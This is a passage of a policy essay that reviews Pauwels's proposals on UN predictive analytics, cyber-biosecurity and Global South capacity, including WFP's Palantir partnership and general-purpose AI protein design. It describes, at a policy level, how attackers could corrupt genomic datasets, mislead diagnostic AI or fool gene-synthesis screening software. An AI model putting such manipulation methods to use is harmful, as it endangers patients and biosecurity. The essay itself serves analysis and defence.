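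The contractual limits are meant to keep sensitive tools from spreading to unvetted organisations. They could work for software built specially for the UN. They are less useful with Palantir, which already serves armies and police forces and, according to Pauwels, drew on its predictive policing work to anticipate the strategies of terrorist groups in Syria. WFP could still forbid Palantir from using WFP data to improve its other products.

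Independent evaluators would need records of the alerts and of what happened afterwards, and they would need someone to act on their findings. WFP's auditors raised serious concerns about the Palantir partnership, but the agency renewed it. WFP's *Audit Reports* page lists the internal audits released under a disclosure policy that its Executive Board approved, but the public learned about the Palantir audit from a leak.

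For grievances, Pauwels relies on national courts and on regional and international human rights bodies. This may not help much, because UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts and people may never learn that an algorithm flagged them. Her better suggestion is to ask before deployment which harms would be hard to repair, and to examine those most closely. Data theft is one example, because no court can make copied records secret again. In May 2026 an intruder breached a WFP registration app used only in Palestine. The African Mirror's headline was *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*, though The Record reported that it was not yet clear whether any information had leaked. WFP said the breach did not affect SCOPE.

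### Albrecht's approval process and UN practice

Albrecht cites the 2020 brief and shares its concerns about surveillance and automation bias. He mainly recommends the precautionary principle, which here means testing a predictive tool for harm before using it widely. The UN would test models in a controlled setting and approve them much as regulators approve medical innovations. This is simpler than Pauwels's list and probably easier to enforce, because the UN would approve or reject each model at a definite point.

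But Albrecht doesn't say who that would be. His suggested test sites include the UN's political and peacekeeping departments, which would also use the tools, whereas a drug regulator is separate from the hospital that wants the drug. He also proposes no grievance process. Albrecht worries that too much caution would deprive peacekeepers of useful tools, while Pauwels counts a decision not to deploy a tool as one of the benefits of involving local civil society.

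UN bodies have adopted parts of this agenda. WFP has privacy impact assessments, but an internal audit found that staff did not consistently complete them or use them to check partner organisations. The Palantir audit shows that WFP also has internal evaluation. Albrecht reports that the UN's digital peacekeeping strategy recognises "collective data harms" and favours a do-no-harm approach. This is close in spirit to a theory of harm, but it is not an agreed method.

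The other safeguards look weaker in practice. Martínez and Hiebert wrote in October 2025 that the UN had no standard mechanism for assessing the risks of sharing data with companies and outside security forces. They also saw a pattern of the peacekeeping department planning technology purchases before deciding how to use the technology, the reverse of a phase-gate review. Their article warrants some caution because it seems to misplace the Congolese militia example in Western Sahara. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Data for Peace* programme, which brings together specialists in early warning, also says policies and regulations are struggling to keep up with the technology.

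None of the seven safeguards appears to have an outside enforcer that could halt a UN deployment. Purpose limitation and contractual limits depend on the agency that signed the contract, and evaluation depends on managers who can choose to continue. Host governments, however, can halt a deployment. Martínez and Hiebert report that the Central African Republic bans drones from parts of its airspace, which left the UN mission there with unspent money in its drone budget. A government might impose such a ban to protect its citizens' privacy or to hide its own forces' actions from the UN.

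## Protecting biotechnology and building capacity in the Global South

Pauwels's safeguards for conflict prevention mostly concern who may see data and how they may use it, but in her work on biotechnology she worries more about data being altered unnoticed. This risk falls under cyber-biosecurity, the protection of biological data, laboratories and biotechnology from digital attack and manipulation. Pauwels wrote an early article with Richardson, Connell and colleagues (2019) calling for cooperation on cyber-biosecurity. The field is so new that researchers still disagree about its name and boundaries, as Greenbaum (2023) notes in the essay collection *Cyberbiosecurity*.

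Pauwels describes the problem in *Cyber-biosecurity* (Pauwels 2021), a short paper for Hybrid CoE, a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats. Much of biology is now done on computers. Algorithms predict what a mutation will do, software runs automated laboratories, and researchers on different continents work from the same datasets. She calls the digital infrastructure behind this work "a global public good".

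The paper doesn't define the term. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. An open database of virus genomes comes close, but hospitals keep patients' records private, and companies own much of the software and many of the laboratories. The label fits the reliability of shared data better than the infrastructure as a whole. If someone corrupts a widely used dataset, the error affects every laboratory that trains a model on it, and no single country or company has much reason to pay for checking the data for everyone else.

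Pauwels warns that false entries in a medical or genomic dataset could lead researchers to wrong conclusions and doctors to wrong diagnoses. Interference with a factory's sensors could spoil vaccines or produce substandard medicines. Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, use software to recognise dangerous requests, and an attacker could mislead that software too.

Pauwels's evidence for this is mostly experimental. In 2018, researchers at Ben-Gurion University added false lung tumours to hospital scans, and the misdiagnosis rate rose above 90%. A Harvard team misled software that diagnoses skin cancer, and Sandia National Laboratories found a weakness in software that analyses genomes. Pauwels introduces these examples by writing that hacks "have already resulted in the manipulation of sensitive information", which sounds as if criminals had done it to real patients, but the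 studies she cites for this are researchers' demonstrations.

Pauwels cites one real campaign, which targeted organisations that kept COVID-19 vaccines cold in 2020. The attackers were after login credentials. Pauwels suggests that they may also have wanted to tamper with shipping information, but that is a guess. A later review, *Cyberbiosecurity in Action*, gives ransomware in healthcare as an example of an observed incident and describes attacks encoded in DNA as proofs of concept. The shortage of known tampering cases is less reassuring than it looks, because a hospital that would notice ransomware at once might never discover that someone had changed its files.

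Pauwels thinks the worst effect would be on public trust, which even a few successful attacks could damage. If a health ministry had to admit that it couldn't tell which of its test results were genuine, people would have reason to doubt all of them.

### What governments and companies would do

Pauwels ends her Hybrid CoE paper by asking policymakers and technologists to use foresight to work out what "dual use" now means across AI, cybersecurity and biology, and to look for weaknesses where the fields meet. She does so even though Hybrid CoE says that papers in the series don't offer direct recommendations. Governments have traditionally tried to contain biological weapons by controlling access to equipment, materials and listed organisms, but these controls don't protect digital files.

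She repeats both requests and also calls for new technical standards in "How to Protect Biotechnology and Biosecurity from Adversarial AI Attacks?", her chapter in Greenbaum's book. Encryption would protect stored data. Secure multiparty computation would let several laboratories calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. A cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would reveal later changes, because altering even one letter of a DNA sequence produces a different code. Pauwels also wants organisations to simulate how people store and retrieve sensitive data, to find weak points before an attacker does.

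These are sensible measures, and other industries already use some of them. But a checksum can show only that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was calculated, not that the file was correct to begin with. An October 2025 World Economic Forum article warns that portable DNA sequencers, especially those used in the field, often lack integrity checks. If such a machine records a false sequence, a checksum calculated afterward won't reveal the error.

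Pauwels also asks whether international law already forbids these attacks. Citing a 2019 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, she notes that states haven't agreed on whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage counts as an "attack", or on whether data are an "object" that the law protects. To fill the gap, she turns to the Second Oxford Statement, in which international lawyers declared that states may not use cyber operations to do significant harm to COVID-19 vaccine research, manufacture or distribution. She suggests that the same reasoning could cover quality control in a biotechnology factory and human genomic data in a research trial.

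The statement is a weak basis for so much, since it concerns one disease and comes from experts who can't bind governments. By Pauwels's own account, it doesn't cover the pathogen genomes that screening software learns from, even though a corrupted screening system could let a dangerous order through. A paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, proposes a more direct remedy. It would widen the definition of biological weapons under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention to include digital attacks that corrupt biological work. The convention has no inspectorate to verify compliance even under the present definition, so the change would mostly help states to condemn an attack afterwards.

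Pauwels relies on companies for much of the practical work. Biotechnology firms would work with public bodies on securing genomic data, and gene-synthesis companies are already developing software to assess what an unfamiliar sequence might do. AI and cybersecurity companies own the most effective tools for detecting attacks, and she expects governments to depend on them increasingly. She recognises that this gives the companies "unprecedented power", but she doesn't say what obligations they would have in return.

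The chapter gives international bodies a less specific role, calling for multilateral responses without naming an institution to lead them. A company that discovered corrupted data would have no obvious place to report it, and might keep quiet to protect its reputation. Requiring companies to report corrupted data to a named body would probably do more good than creating another forum.

International leadership looks harder to arrange in light of Pauwels's later work for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. In *AI x Biotech*, published in April 2025, she writes that the United States and Germany increasingly see the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biology, as an extension of critical infrastructure. She calls it "a strategic domain". Governments tend to guard strategic assets, and calling those assets a public good is unlikely to persuade them to let foreign partners in. In her follow-up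 paper that autumn, Pauwels asked multilateral bodies to develop norms, accountability and ways to prepare.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a definition of cyberbiosecurity and connected it with the 2023 New Agenda for Peace, in which the Secretary-General urges states to prevent the weaponisation of emerging fields. Mazeaud and Kastelic (2025), writing for UNIDIR in *Cyberbiosecurity*, considered whether cyberbiosecurity is a matter of international peace and security. UNIDIR can inform negotiations, but it has no authority over laboratories or suppliers.

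### General-purpose models that design proteins

Companies outside biotechnology now also make products that can do this kind of biology. General-purpose AI models can design new proteins, as OpenAI showed with its GPT-6 models in November 2026. Specialised biology models usually did this work before. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*, Microsoft sees the two kinds of model converging, along with laboratory automation and AI agents. The company argues that this combination can speed up legitimate research but complicates biosecurity policy.

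In her chapter, Pauwels treats AI companies mainly as defenders of biotechnology and doesn't plan for developers of general-purpose AI becoming suppliers of biological designs. An agreement that covered only biotechnology firms would now miss someone who did the design work with a general-purpose model, so the developers of those models would have to join too.

The companies that make DNA remain important because a protein design does nothing until somebody produces the molecule. Microsoft calls them a critical checkpoint, according to Digital Watch. Microsoft sells general-purpose AI, so it has an interest in making other companies responsible for the checkpoint, but its point is still sound. A screener that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences may miss a protein unlike anything in nature. In her 2021 paper, Pauwels described government-funded programmes that try to predict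 what a sequence will do even when the combination is new. Those programmes matter more now, and so does her worry that somebody might corrupt them.

### Why weak protection in one country matters to others

Pauwels argues for helping poorer countries on grounds of both fairness and self-interest. In her 2019 report on converging risks, she warned that states in the Global South would be the first targets of "data-predation and value exfiltration", meaning that outsiders would take their data and profit from it. She also feared that a state without secure systems could become an "ungoverned cyberspace" and a liability for its whole region.

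Weak laboratory security in one country can endanger the wider region. Suppose that four neighbouring countries share the genomes of viruses they detect. An intruder in the least protected laboratory could plant a false report of a drug-resistant strain, which could lead all four to change their treatment or close their borders. The three other countries therefore have good reason to help pay for security in the country where it is weakest.

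In *What's needed to prevent cyberbiosecurity threats and protect vulnerable countries*, a 2020 article for the World Economic Forum, Pauwels singled out countries with outdated medical, biotechnology and computer systems as vulnerable. NTI's *Risky Business* similarly argues that gaps in healthcare and biosecurity make countries in the Global South particularly vulnerable to biological threats. But a country can be vulnerable to epidemics without being an attractive target for hackers. The most valuable genomic data and the most automated factories are largely in rich countries, and clinics that keep paper records can't have them altered remotely. The digital risk grows as a country acquires sequencers and cloud services, which is a strong argument for supplying security along with the equipment.

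In the 2019 report, Pauwels proposed that willing states exchange data, talent, technology and security practices with countries in the Global South. For example, two public health institutes might work together, with one providing machines and training the staff who protect them, and the other providing samples, local expertise and early news of outbreaks. The report calls these transfers "mutually beneficial", but that depends on the terms. Kenya shows what can happen when the people who supply the data have little say.

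### Kenya, and the danger inside the system

*The Anatomy of Information Disorders in Africa* (Pauwels 2020), a study of elections, uses Kenya as a main case. It reports that in the 2013 and 2017 campaigns, the data-analytics companies Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group helped to profile Kenyan voters and craft messages for them, while the major parties built their own networks for reaching particular groups. Inflammatory propaganda targeted ethnic and economic divisions. From the spring of 2019, a new identity programme scanned the fingerprints and faces of nearly 40 million people.

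Pauwels sees weak data protection as the link between these events. Where privacy laws have little force in practice, parties and companies can combine personal records and use them to target people. She adds that firms like SCL had spent years analysing data on the health, nutrition and sanitation of African populations, so election data and health data aren't very well separated. The study is less convincing about the effects, because a party's hiring of a consultancy doesn't prove that the firm's messages changed votes.

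The study recommends crisis and scenario planning with the bodies that run elections, more accountability and a stronger civil society, and a research partnership on hate speech. The election planning looks more practical than the Global Foresight Observatory because an election commission has a fixed date to prepare for and some authority to act on what it learns.

This picture of Africa is incomplete. Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town, has called for research into what Africans do with digital tools. Pauwels's study mentions that people and civil society groups in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were questioning the bargain between individual rights and state control, but it mainly describes what governments and foreign companies do to them. Kenya's own courts issued the 2021 ruling against the identity programme. That ruling depended on legal capacity, which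 isn't among the four things the 2019 report proposed that states exchange.

In another chapter of Greenbaum's book, Roba Abbas and colleagues question how cyber-biosecurity frames danger. The textbook picture of computer security has a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper, with a boundary to keep the eavesdropper out. Abbas and colleagues ask what happens when the receiver acts in bad faith. They write that poor and underserved people are often more at risk in such cases because the party that holds the data is so much more powerful.

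Pauwels's 2021 paper is mainly about adversaries who break into systems or tamper with data. Encryption and checksums protect well against them, but they don't stop a ministry or company that is authorized to open a file from misusing it. This is a serious problem for her biotechnology proposals. Her Africa study shows that she knows this danger well, but the technical standards in her 2023 chapter don't address it.

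### Who would control the exchanged data?

The exchanges would raise the same problem. If an African laboratory sent virus genomes to a foreign partner, the partner might store them on its own servers and use them to train a model. The laboratory could later withdraw, but the model would already have been trained on the data. Purpose limitation would help only if the original agreement specified whether training was allowed and who could use the resulting model.

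IT for Change's *AI's Large Looting Models* predicts that such arrangements will go badly. It argues that large technology companies are turning biodiversity into "a digital input for AI models" and speeding up biopiracy, the taking of biological resources without a fair return. Its language is polemical, but who gets the return is the right question. An October 2025 paper from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues that digitalisation is repeating older patterns of dependency and recommends that countries of the Global South pursue digital sovereignty.

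However, Pauwels noted in 2020 that if many countries required local data storage, the World Health Organization and other UN agencies would find it harder to pool data in a pandemic. She doesn't resolve the tension between her idea of a global public good, which supports sharing data, and her concern about exploitation, which supports controlling it.

Secure multiparty computation, which Pauwels later recommended, would partly solve this problem. Several countries could calculate how fast a variant was spreading without sharing their records with each other. They would still have to agree on who owned the result and whether countries that contributed data would get affordable access to a vaccine developed from it. The contract should settle those terms before any samples leave the laboratory, while the poorer partner can still use them as leverage.

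### What has followed

The UN's later measures deal with AI capacity in general. In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI and a network of centres to develop skills. In the Global Digital Compact, member states were more cautious about money and asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. A voluntary fund depends on donors, who may prefer to pay for projects that use their own companies' products. A health institute also can't plan ten years of security maintenance around a donation that may not be repeated.

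Biosecurity organisations have made narrower proposals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative called in 2025 for a global platform on AI and biology safeguards, five years after Pauwels asked for "global prevention platforms". The October 2025 article from the World Economic Forum describes attacks that can sharply reduce the accuracy of AI models, so a platform could usefully begin by testing biological AI tools with simulated attacks and sharing the weaknesses it found. Neither task would need a treaty, but controlling access to the tools would be more delicate. Somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust, and a scientist at a little-known university could lose out to one at a famous laboratory.

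According to a September 2025 article, also from the World Economic Forum (2025), "risks will multiply" if only a few countries write the rules, own the infrastructure and train the experts. This is a reason to include poorer countries in such decisions. The launch panel for Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI x Biotech* was a modest step in that direction because it included Sofonias Tessema, who leads work on pathogen genomics at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), alongside Pauwels and two company founders. A regional body like Africa CDC could negotiate data terms for many countries at once, which would give them more leverage than a single laboratory has.

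Training is further along. Daily Maverick (2026) describes several programmes for Africa's biosecurity workforce, including the African STARS Fellowship and fellowships in pathogen detection, that build technical skills and connect specialists with international networks. Of the four things Pauwels wanted states to exchange, talent is the hardest for a foreign partner to withdraw, although trained specialists can leave for better-paid jobs abroad.
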